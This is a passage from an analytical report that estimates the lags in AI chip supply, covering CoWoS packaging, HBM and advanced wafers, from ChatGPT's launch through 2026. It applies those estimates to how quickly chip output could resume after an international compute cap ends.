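The delivery range comes from Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*, written in June 2023. The memory range comes from TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%*, published that August.

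The first five rows add up to 9.5 months at the low end, 15.5 in the middle and 22.5 at the high end. That range is too wide because it counts the uncertainty about Nvidia's order date twice. TSMC took about two months or more to order tools if Nvidia placed its order in early February, but almost no time if Nvidia ordered in late April. Either way, TSMC ordered the tools in April, four to five months after the launch. When an event's date is known, it is better to use that date than to add up the stages before it.

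### Why the stages overlap

TSMC ordered its tools in several waves, and each wave went through delivery, installation and qualification separately. After the waves of 2023, TSMC placed another in March 2024 for delivery in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024). Using reported delivery dates where they exist and the middle values elsewhere gives this timetable:

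| Tools ordered | Tools delivered | First chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | around the end of August 2023 | March 2024 |
| June 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 |
| October 2023 | March–April 2024 | October 2024 |
| March 2024 | October–December 2024 | May 2025 |

Each wave took 11 to 15 months from order to sale, and together these times add up to about 49 months. But only 25 or 26 months passed between the April 2023 order and the first chips from the March 2024 wave, because TSMC was installing some tools while it waited for others.

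Stages can also overlap within one plant. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reports that TSMC planned to install 2,000 machines in the former Innolux factory between April and the end of 2025, and to start regular output in the second half of that year. The first lines would therefore be running before the last machines were installed, so adding the whole installation period to the lag would date the first output too late.

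### The longest chain

The total lag is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. To find it, work forward from the demand signal:

start of a step = the latest finish among the steps it depends on

finish of a step = its start + its duration

Project planners call the longest chain of steps the critical path. Speeding up a step shortens the total time only if the step is on this path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

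The processor dies were not on this path in 2023. A wafer started in mid-March, when Nvidia probably placed its first enlarged order, would have been ready for packaging by mid-September even if it took six months, the high estimate. The first new packaging line was not ready until about January 2024, so the dies could wait in the die bank that Patel and colleagues described. Because the dies were already made by then, the chain ends with only the two months from packaging to sale, not the H100's full cycle time.

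Constructing the building did not lengthen the total wait at Zhunan either, because the plant opened almost three months before the first tools were due under the middle estimate, but it did lengthen the wait at Chiayi.

The timing of the memory expansion is harder to establish. In August 2023 TrendForce expected most of the new HBM capacity to be ready by the second quarter of 2024. Subtracting 9 to 12 months for delivery and testing suggests that the memory makers ordered the tools between April and September 2023. Their new capacity would then have been ready 16 to 19 months after ChatGPT's launch, later than the first new packaging lines. The packaging lines could start on time only if they had memory from lines that were already running or that SK hynix had ordered earlier. Otherwise memory would have delayed the first additional chips, which would have been sold two months after the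 memory was ready, 18 to 21 months after the launch.

One HBM stack takes more than two quarters to make, from starting the wafer to final packaging (Wu, 2024, *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*). That time partly overlaps with the 9 to 12 months for tools, because the memory makers could start wafers on their existing DRAM lines before the extra tools were ready, so adding the two in full would overstate the total.

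### From ChatGPT's launch to chips sold

For packaging, the longest chain starts with ChatGPT's launch and passes through the April 2023 tool order. The table counts the months from the launch:

| Event | Low | Middle | High | Date of middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC orders tools | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | Mid-April 2023 |
| Tools arrive | 7 | 9 | 11 | End of August 2023 |
| Line is installed and qualified | 10 | 13.5 | 17 | Mid-January 2024 |
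| First chips are sold | 11.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 | Mid-March 2024 |

The low total assumes that every stage was as short as possible, and the high total assumes that every stage was as long as possible. If the errors in the four intervals were independent, they would partly cancel out. The half-widths of the four ranges are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 months, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.2 months, which would narrow the total to about 13 to 18 months. But the errors are probably not independent, because a toolmaker with too many orders is likely to be late with both deliveries and installation. The true range is therefore wider than 13 to 18 months but narrower than the range between the low and high totals.

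The middle value of 15.5 months falls within the 13 to 19 months estimated earlier for the first shipments from new lines. Both estimates use the same figures for installation and packaging, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The faster growth in Nvidia's shipments in early 2024 is a more independent check.

If the April tools belonged to a smaller, earlier plan, the chain should pass through the June orders instead, and the middle value becomes 17.5 months.

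Other packaging companies may have responded sooner. Amkor began supplying Nvidia with packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2023, 10 to 13 months after the launch, according to TrendForce. On Nvidia's call of 23 August 2023, Colette Kress said the company had already qualified additional capacity and suppliers for steps such as CoWoS packaging (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). According to the stage table, tools ordered in April would have been ready in October at the earliest, so any line that Nvidia had qualified by August was most likely spare capacity that already existed. But if Amkor installed new tools for Nvidia, the capacity lag was shorter than 15.5 months.

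### How long capacity took to double

Another way to measure the response needs no stage dates. It counts the months until capacity reaches a chosen multiple of its starting level.

Packaging capacity was about 8,000 wafers a month in mid-2023. It had probably changed little since ChatGPT's launch, because TSMC resumed ordering tools only in April. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges are 14,500 at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, which is 13, 25 and 37 months after the launch. Assuming straight-line growth between those dates,

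months to target = months to the last year-end below the target + 12 × (target − capacity then) ÷ (growth over the following year).

- Double, 16,000: 13 + 12 × 1,500 ÷ 23,000 = 13.8 months
- Four times, 32,000: 13 + 12 × 17,500 ÷ 23,000 = 22.1 months
- Eight times, 64,000: 25 + 12 × 26,500 ÷ 32,500 = 34.8 months

The table repeats the calculation with the high and low ends of Epoch AI's ranges, then subtracts 4.5 months to count from mid-April 2023.

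| Multiple | From launch: midpoints | High capacity figures | Low capacity figures | From April 2023: midpoints (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 9.3 (8.5–10.1) |
| 4 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 17.6 (16.5–18.9) |
| 8 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 30.3 (28.7–32.1) |

By the midpoints, the second doubling took about 8 months and the third about 13. TSMC added more wafers a month in 2025 than in 2024, but from a much higher base.

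The starting level matters more than the year-end ranges. If capacity was 12,000 instead of 8,000, doubling took 18 months and quadrupling took 29. The lower figure is more likely. TechPowerUp's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) reports a June 2023 TrendForce forecast that capacity would reach 12,000 only at the end of that year. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) expected CoWoS output of 110,000 units that year. If those units are wafers, the average is about 9,200 a month. But the same article puts capacity at 150,000 to 300,000 units a year, so it is weak support for the lower figure.

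Assuming straight-line growth hides the steps in which capacity rose. In an extreme case, suppose capacity stayed at 14,500 until the end of June 2024, when the tools from the October wave began to come into use, and then rose steadily to 37,500 by December. Capacity would have doubled after 19.4 months instead of 13.8, but the quadrupling date would barely change, from 22.1 months to 23.6. The doubling date is therefore much less reliable than it looks, and the quadrupling date is a better basis for comparison.

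This measure also includes every source of capacity, so capacity could double at about the time the first new line was ready, before any chips from that line had been sold. Some of the growth in 2023 came from rearranging existing plants. According to Zafar's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report*, changes to machines account for the increase to 15,000 wafers per month.

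### Larger packages mean fewer chips per wafer

Eight times as many wafers does not mean eight times as many chips. The number of chips is

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work.

The number of packages per wafer depends mainly on the size of the interposer. Chipmakers give that size as a multiple of the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The limit is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimeters. In 2024, TSMC began using CoWoS-L, a newer version of the process, to produce interposers 3.5 times the reticle limit. It planned to introduce an interposer 5.5 times the limit in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025).

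A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. By area alone, it can hold at most 23 interposers of the smaller size or 14 of the larger, and the real numbers are lower because square pieces waste space at the round edge. Going from 3.5 to 5.5 times the limit cuts the number of packages per wafer by about 36%. If capacity grew from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month while every product made that change, the total number of packages would fall by 9%.

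Nvidia's figures show this effect. Epoch AI estimates that the company's use of CoWoS wafers doubled from about 187,000 in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025. Yet in the third quarter of 2025 it shipped slightly fewer chips than a year earlier. Some of the extra wafers went into chips that Nvidia had not sold, including about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 and 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that export controls kept it from selling. At roughly 20 chips per wafer, about Nvidia's average in 2024, these unsold chips account for around a third of the increase in wafers. Larger packages probably explain most of the rest.

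Computing power grew faster than the number of wafers because each new package performs much more computation than an older one. Wafer capacity therefore overstates the growth in chips but understates the growth in H100-equivalents.

### Common errors and how to spot them

People often count announced capacity as output. A capacity figure is a plan or forecast if it is for a date later than the article it appears in. Zafar mentions earlier reports that TSMC might reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023, twice what it reportedly had. A less obvious case is the March 2024 forecast that new tool orders could lift capacity above 40,000 by the end of that year. The tools were due in the fourth quarter, which left almost no time to install and qualify them. Plans can also be too low. In May 2024 TSMC planned to more than quadruple its 2023 capacity by the end of 2026 (AnandTech's *TSMC to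 Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026*). Counting from 14,500 wafers a month, it passed that mark around August 2025.

Someone who quotes a lag without naming the event that ends it may be confusing one end date with another. For example, "the time it took to add capacity" could refer to either of two figures. The first chips from new lines came about 15 months after ChatGPT's launch. In July 2023, TSMC expected the shortage to ease toward the end of 2024, about 25 months after the launch.

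When prices rise, revenue grows faster than the number of units, so an estimate based on revenue overstates the growth in volume. For 2024, TrendForce forecast that HBM volume would grow 105%, measured in bits, and that HBM revenue would grow 127%. These figures imply an 11% rise in the average price per bit (2.27 / 2.05), which a revenue-based estimate would have counted as extra memory.

The response time in 2023 also depended on conditions such as spare dies or an empty cleanroom, so a single number of months is misleading without them. Even at TSMC the stages have changed length. The wait for tools grew from at most six months in mid-2023 to between seven and nine for the March 2024 wave. Over the same years TSMC sped up construction of its packaging plants, to as little as 18 months, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand*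 (2024). By September 2025 it was ordering tools while customers' products were still in development, so part of the wait for tools no longer adds to the total time. The scarcest input has changed too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* names TSMC's most advanced processor wafers as one of the biggest constraints, so the longest chain may now run through a wafer fab.

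## Why the 2023 response was quick and the same steps take longer in 2026

The first chips from new packaging lines came 15.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, and they would have taken longer if chipmakers had been busier. In early 2023, weak sales of phones, PCs and memory had left chipmakers with idle lines. TSMC had a large packaging plant almost ready to fill, and Nvidia's best chip was already on sale. By 2026, most of that slack was gone.

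### The slack of early 2023

TSMC was using less than 70% of its capacity for the process family that includes the H100's, leaving about 30% idle. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers needed only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. Nvidia's business outside AI was also weak, as Kress reported on its call of 24 May 2023. Gaming revenue had fallen 38% in a year, and demand for ordinary server infrastructure remained soft. If TSMC's lines had been full, Nvidia would have had to wait for a new fab, and a shortage of dies would have limited supply more than packaging did.

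TSMC also had a plant at Zhunan ready for new packaging tools, which saved it about a year compared with Chiayi, where it had to build one first.

The memory makers could convert production lines to HBM cheaply because ordinary memory was selling at a loss. The converted lines produced extra HBM about two years before SK hynix's new cleanroom did.

The H100 was already in production too. Huang told analysts on the May 2023 call that Nvidia had been in full production of both Hopper and Ampere, the A100's generation, when ChatGPT appeared. Nvidia's press release that day also listed the H100 as in production. Huang had an interest in presenting the company as ready, but the H100 was already bringing in much more revenue than the A100 by January 2023. If the demand had arrived a year earlier, Nvidia could have offered only the A100, which has about a third of the H100's computing power.

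### Packaging tools and buildings in 2026

The wait for packaging tools lengthened between 2023 and early 2024 and has changed little since. Tools that TSMC ordered in March 2024 took seven to nine months to arrive. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported in July that lead times were at least seven to nine months. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put them at eight months, although the headline describes them as stretching.

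Replacing the 4.5 months of 2023 with eight months raises the total from 15.5 months to 19. This assumes that a building, dies and memory are all available and that the other stages take as long as before.

The longer wait for tools matters less when TSMC orders ahead. By October 2024 it had already ordered tools for 2026, and by December 2025 Nvidia had booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. TSMC also plans to give suppliers its technical requirements for new packages six quarters before production, so that they can test parts earlier, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). An eight-month wait for tools need not delay production if TSMC foresees demand a year ahead, but it adds the full eight months if the demand is a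 surprise.

Demand still surprised TSMC in 2026. In September, Cliff Hou, one of its two chief operating officers, said the company's equipment needs had risen 90% between the end of 2025 and July (TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026)). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) describes this as a rise in TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would buy for 2026, to 1.5 times the original forecast in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July. These figures cover all of TSMC's tools, and the company had not necessarily received any of the additional ones.

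TSMC's spending plans rose much less. Over roughly the same period, it raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about 15% at the midpoints, so it will probably receive and pay for much of the extra equipment after 2026. Its quarterly spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. A shortage of tools could explain the drop, but so could the timing of payments.

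TSMC's statements about tool supply differ. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on 16 July, Wendell Huang said the company worked with toolmakers well in advance and did not "foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. But in October TSMC described equipment supply as still tight, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Both statements could be true, because toolmakers can deliver what TSMC ordered early and still struggle to meet a forecast that has nearly doubled since. TSMC can also be slow to place orders. In July toolmakers were still waiting for it to decide how to divide its packaging orders among them, and some feared the wait would delay deliveries.

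Hou said TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, compared with four or five at a time in the past. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers, and will use the space to support its advanced processes. New floor space is opening regularly, but TSMC has planned most of it for demand it already expects, so it might not have a spare building like Zhunan if demand unexpectedly jumps again.

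Even so, packaging capacity is growing faster than ever in absolute terms. The table uses midpoints of the estimates for past years, and all figures are in wafers per month.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity | Added that year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 23,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 32,500 | 1.9 |
| 2026 (projected) | 130,000 | 60,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 | at least 70,000 | at least 1.5 |
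| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | up to 60,000 | up to 1.3 |

The 2026 figure is the midpoint of the 120,000 to 140,000 range in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The 2027 figure comes from Chen's July report, and the 2028 figure from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). If the 2026 projection is right, TSMC will have added about four times its end-of-2023 capacity in a single year.

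### Why processor wafers ran short

In 2023, TSMC had more wafer capacity than Nvidia could use. By 2026, capacity for its 3-nanometer process, the generation after the H100's, was short even though TSMC was expanding it quickly. That capacity reportedly rose from about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter (TrendForce (2026), *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times). In mid-September, 3-nanometer wafers, the newer 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS were all still in short supply (Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

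This is surprising given that AI chips used only 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. But a small share does not mean that the rest is spare. Other customers were paying for most of those wafers, to make phone, PC and server processors. If AI chips use a share *s* of lines that are already full, and their use grows by a factor *g* while everyone else's stays the same, then

extra capacity needed = *s* × (*g* − 1)

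as a fraction of existing capacity. With *s* = 12%, one doubling of AI demand needs 12% more capacity. A second doubling needs a further 24% of the original capacity. TSMC said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. On full lines, a single doubling of AI demand is enough to exceed that rate, whereas in 2023 the idle lines could have absorbed it.

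Epoch AI's 12% also covers processes from 3 to 5 nanometers as a single group, but AI chips have been moving within it. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that they were switching rapidly from 4 to 3 nanometers between late 2025 and 2026. Most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2 nanometers. TrendForce expected 3-nanometer capacity to overtake 5- and 4-nanometer capacity only by the end of 2026, so until then it made up less than half of the group's capacity. If all the AI wafers of 2025 had moved to 3 nanometers, they would have taken more than 24% of 3-nanometer capacity, even without any growth in AI demand.

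AI chips were also getting larger, so each used more wafer area. TSMC uses 3-nanometer wafers for the base dies of some HBM stacks too, so a wafer shortage can reduce the supply of memory. In July Wei said demand was also coming from the ordinary processors that AI agents need alongside accelerators.

Buyers had few other places to go. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometers, and designers fix most chips to one manufacturer's process one to three years in advance. TSMC's planning made the shortage worse. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company had historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target. It broke with that practice for 3 nanometers, but the new fabs were still at least several months from production:

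| New 3-nanometer fab | Volume production (plan) |
|---|---|
| Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), on TSMC's October call, reports the Arizona date and the second Tainan fab. Wei had said in April that building a fab takes two to three years (techsoda, 2026, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). The planned dates can look quicker because TSMC may start work on a fab well before announcing it.

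Wafer fabs take longer than packaging plants to start production even after the building is finished. Construction of the Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, at least 14 months before its planned production, while installation and qualification at the Chiayi packaging plant took at most eight or nine months. The tools are one likely reason. Advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost more than $150 million each, while CoWoS lines do not, as TrendForce notes.

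TSMC did find some extra capacity in 2026 by converting 5-nanometer tools to 3 nanometers and raising the productivity of its existing fabs. The 3-nanometer share of its wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, while total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up a constant share of total revenue, 3-nanometer revenue grew by about 72% in two quarters. Prices were reportedly due to rise by up to 15%, but even with that increase, volume would have grown by about half before any of the new fabs opened.

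Revenue from 5 nanometers stayed roughly flat over the same two quarters, so the conversions do not seem to have caused a large loss there. But they reduce the capacity available for older AI chips, including the H100, so Nvidia could find it harder to meet a new surge in demand by making more of a chip it already knows how to build.

### The changing order of scarce inputs

| Period | Main limit on AI chips | Also scarce |
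|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | HBM |
| 2024 | Packaging | HBM |
| End of 2025 | HBM | Packaging |
| 2026 | HBM or 3-nanometer wafers, depending on the buyer | Packaging, substrates |

The last row is the least certain. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026), from a consultancy, argues that the main limit moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026. Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June, but early estimates put SK hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's Rubin chips at 60–70%. SemiAnalysis instead emphasizes TSMC's most advanced wafers. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

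These accounts can all be right if different buyers face different shortages, with some waiting for memory and others for packaging. TrendForce reports that Nvidia was among the first to notice that supply was tightening and secured wafers, packaging, HBM and other materials early. Google was slower to secure some critical components, and the resulting shortages held back its products.

Packaging seems to be catching up. Investors cited by TrendForce in June expected the CoWoS shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, as other packaging firms add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. In August Jun He, the TSMC vice president who runs its packaging business, said the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was "getting very close" to meeting demand. His job gives him a reason to sound optimistic, but the capacity estimates support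 his claim about growth.

He named memory and ABF, an insulating film used in package substrates, as the next bottlenecks. The chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, said in September that the industry relied on small and medium-sized Japanese firms for key tools and materials. These firms received little attention in 2023, when TSMC's own lines limited supply. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 the strain had also reached older chip processes and outside packaging firms, which were raising their prices.

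Converting a production line to HBM costs memory makers more than it did in 2023, because they now give up highly profitable sales of ordinary memory. Winbond, a Taiwanese maker of ordinary memory, was running its fabs at full capacity by the first quarter of 2026, according to Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026). Large cloud companies were signing long-term contracts to secure ordinary memory, and Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Building a new plant instead of converting a line takes years.

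### Whether the lag lengthened or the target grew

A shortage can persist even when factories respond as quickly as before. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and considered a shortage that year fairly unlikely. A year later the projection was 120,000 to 140,000, about half more than that forecast, but CoWoS was still short because demand had grown even more.

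The size of the shortage alone doesn't show whether supply took longer to arrive or demand grew faster. Suppose TSMC orders just enough tools to meet demand on the order date. If output takes 12 months to arrive and demand grows 50% a year, the new capacity will meet only two-thirds of demand when it opens. The shortfall is the same if output takes 18 months to arrive and demand grows 31% a year.

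The figure that would separate them is the number of months from each wave of tool orders to the first chips sold from those tools. If that number rises, the lag has lengthened. If it stays the same while the shortage continues, demand has grown faster than TSMC planned for. TSMC does not publish it, but the stage estimates allow a rough comparison for packaging:

| Tools ordered | Months from order to first sale | CoWoS wafers per month added |
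|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 11 | 23,000 in 2024 |
| March 2024 | 14 | 32,500 in 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | 14.5 (estimate) | at least 70,000 in 2027 (forecast) |

The last estimate adds eight months for delivery, 4.5 months for installation and qualification, and two months from packaging to sale. Each year's added capacity comes from several waves of orders, so the right-hand column shows only the scale of the expansion. The packaging lag has grown by about a third since 2023, and nearly all of that increase had happened by early 2024. Yearly additions have roughly tripled since 2023. The packaging shortage continues mostly because the target has grown.

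The lag did lengthen for wafers and memory, because a large increase in supply now requires new fabs, whereas in 2023 idle or converted lines were enough. There is little sign that construction itself has slowed. TSMC has moved the Arizona fab's start slightly earlier, and SK hynix opened its second M15X cleanroom about two months early. Delays to such dates would be public evidence that the lag was lengthening further.

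TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei considers its customers' combined forecasts too aggressive, so TSMC tries to discount them and checks whether the customers' data centers are actually being built. In October he said customers were still raising their requests as TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap between wafer supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

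## Estimating reaction time after a compute cap ends

After a compute cap ends, the first extra AI chips could arrive within two months or only after several years, depending mostly on what the cap did to the factories. The 15.5 months between ChatGPT's launch and the first chips from new packaging lines are not a forecast of this delay, because they are the total length of several consecutive stages. Some of those stages might already be complete when a cap ends, and others might take much longer than they did in 2023.

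### The procedure

1. Name what the cap limited: training, chips held, chips made, or some combination.
2. List what is missing on the day it ends. This could be finished chips, dies and memory, qualified lines, tools, buildings, or toolmakers able to fill a large order.
3. Insert the measured time for each missing item and find the longest chain.
4. Adjust for slack. Idle lines and empty cleanrooms shorten the chain, while full order books or shrunken suppliers lengthen it.

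The table gives starting values for step 3, measured from the order to the sale of the first extra chips. These values use the eight-month wait for packaging tools reported in 2026.

| What is missing | Months |
|---|---|
| Packaging work only, with dies and memory in stock | 2 |
| Dies and memory as well | 6–8 |
| Packaging tools, with a cleanroom ready | 14.5 |
| A packaging plant | about 26 |
| A memory plant | 32–35 |

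The 6–8 month estimate is based on memory production, because a memory stack takes over six months to make from a bare wafer. It is unclear whether those six months include the final two months of packaging and sale. The estimates in the bottom two rows are based on TSMC's Chiayi site and SK hynix's M15X, with two months added for packaging and sale.

The next three cases use these times, but the quantities of chips are invented for illustration.

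### A cap on training alone

Suppose a treaty bans large training runs but lets factories keep making chips to run existing models. When the treaty ends, the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and is making another 1.5 million a month. Owners can use any of the 20 million for training as soon as they can spare them from other work.

Exceeding a compute cap would not take many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

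Switching to training may take some extra work because the draft would let inspectors slow the data links between chips, restrict the kinds of arithmetic the chips perform, and power off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Operators would have to reverse these measures, and nobody has measured how long that takes.

The capacity lag delays only growth beyond what the existing lines provide. If companies order more packaging tools on the day the cap ends, the first chips made with those tools arrive 14.5 months later. By then the existing lines have added about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than doubling the stock. If the new lines raise output by half, they add 0.75 million a month, less than 2% of the stock at that point.

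### A cap on output, with the lines kept ready

Suppose packaging lines can complete 400,000 accelerators a month, but a treaty allows only 100,000. If the manufacturers spread the permitted work across all their lines, every line stays qualified, and they need no new tools or buildings when the cap ends.

If chipmakers have enough spare dies and approved memory for 300,000 chips, the first of these chips reach buyers two months after the cap ends. Production at full speed uses up the spare parts in a month. Further increases depend on wafers started after the cap ends, which take six to eight months to become finished accelerators. Output would therefore jump, fall back, and rise again about half a year after the cap ends.

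Manufacturers could avoid the dip by stockpiling more parts, although inspectors might notice. Monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues starts at fabrication and covers high-bandwidth memory as well as processors.

The main adjustment to the estimate is for how the packaging lines were used during the cap. An idle line is available immediately, but one that packages phone chips may be tied up until existing contracts are finished. A line that stopped completely may also have to pass its qualification tests again. Requalifying existing tools should usually take less than the three to six months that new tools needed in 2023.

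### A cap that closed the lines

In the last case, the cap was strict and lasted ten years. The cleanrooms are still there, but packaging companies have sold their tools, and toolmakers have laid off most of the people who built that equipment.

In 2023, TSMC's first wave of tools took about 11 months to go from order to first chip sales. This is a lower bound for the reaction time after a compute cap ends, because it assumes toolmakers can start on orders right away. If they first need a year to rehire engineers and restart their own suppliers, the total is about 23 months. That extra year is a guess, and nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 shows how long such a recovery would take. Chip production would have to wait for the last toolmaker to recover. If the buildings are gone too, construction would add about another year.

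A cap on AI chips would probably not close every part of the supply chain. Packaging and memory-stacking lines, now used almost entirely for AI, would lose nearly all their work, while wafer fabs could keep making processors for phones and PCs. Packaging and memory would therefore take longest to rebuild.

### Known and sudden endings

If everyone knows when a cap will end, suppliers don't have to work out whether the new demand is real, so the recognition lag disappears. They can also order tools in advance. If the remaining stages take L months and suppliers place their orders A months before the cap ends, then

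lag after the end = L − A, or zero if A is larger than L.

For new packaging lines in an existing cleanroom, L is 14.5 months:

| When suppliers order the tools | Months from the cap's end to the first extra chips |
|---|---|
| 15 months or more before | 0 |
| 4 months before | 10.5 |
| On the day it ends | 14.5 |
| 4.5 months after a sudden collapse | 19 |

The four-month row matches a notice period discussed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. Among 86 international agreements, four months is at the 28th percentile, so most notice periods are longer. The paper also warns that developers who are confident an agreement will expire could use its last months to prepare. The agreement might then have to restrict preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

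Companies order far ahead when they trust the demand. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's reported revenue and gross margin imply that the goods it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than 13 quarters, compared with fewer than three in April 2023. This is a very large change, though the totals behind the two figures may not cover the same kinds of commitment, and growing sales will use up the supply sooner.

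Advance orders shorten the lag only if the treaty allows them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any sale of AI chip manufacturing equipment, even within a member country, would need unanimous approval from the treaty's Executive Council. If that rule stayed in force until the cap ended, knowing the end date in advance would remove only the recognition lag.

If the cap collapsed suddenly, there would again be a recognition lag before suppliers ordered tools. The 4.5 months in the table is the time from ChatGPT's launch to TSMC's first tool order. Suppliers would notice the end of a treaty much sooner than they noticed ChatGPT's effect on demand, but they might still hesitate to buy tools if they thought governments could restore the cap within months.

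### Nvidia's H200 restart

Nvidia's attempt to sell its H200 chip in China is the nearest real case of output resuming after a legal barrier eased. In December 2025, President Trump allowed H200 exports to China in return for a 25% fee. Reuters' *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips* (2025) reported that by the end of the month, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more, and a source expected that work to start in the second quarter of 2026. However, Caixin Global (2026) reported that mass production had resumed by 6 January.

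Beijing had not yet approved imports of the chips. By early March Nvidia had stopped H200 production and moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026). Nvidia had made around 250,000 H200s by then. This figure most likely covers only chips for the new Chinese orders, since Nvidia already had far more than that in stock in December. According to the report, Nvidia could restore H200 capacity within about three months and sell from stock in the meantime.

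Less than two weeks later, on 17 March, Jensen Huang announced another restart of H200 production for China. He told reporters that Nvidia had licenses for many customers in China and had received purchase orders, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had still not delivered any of the chips.

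Deliveries of H200s to China remained negligible in mid-July, even though more buyers had licenses (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived that summer and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). At the planned price of about $27,000 each, that is at most 33,000 chips.

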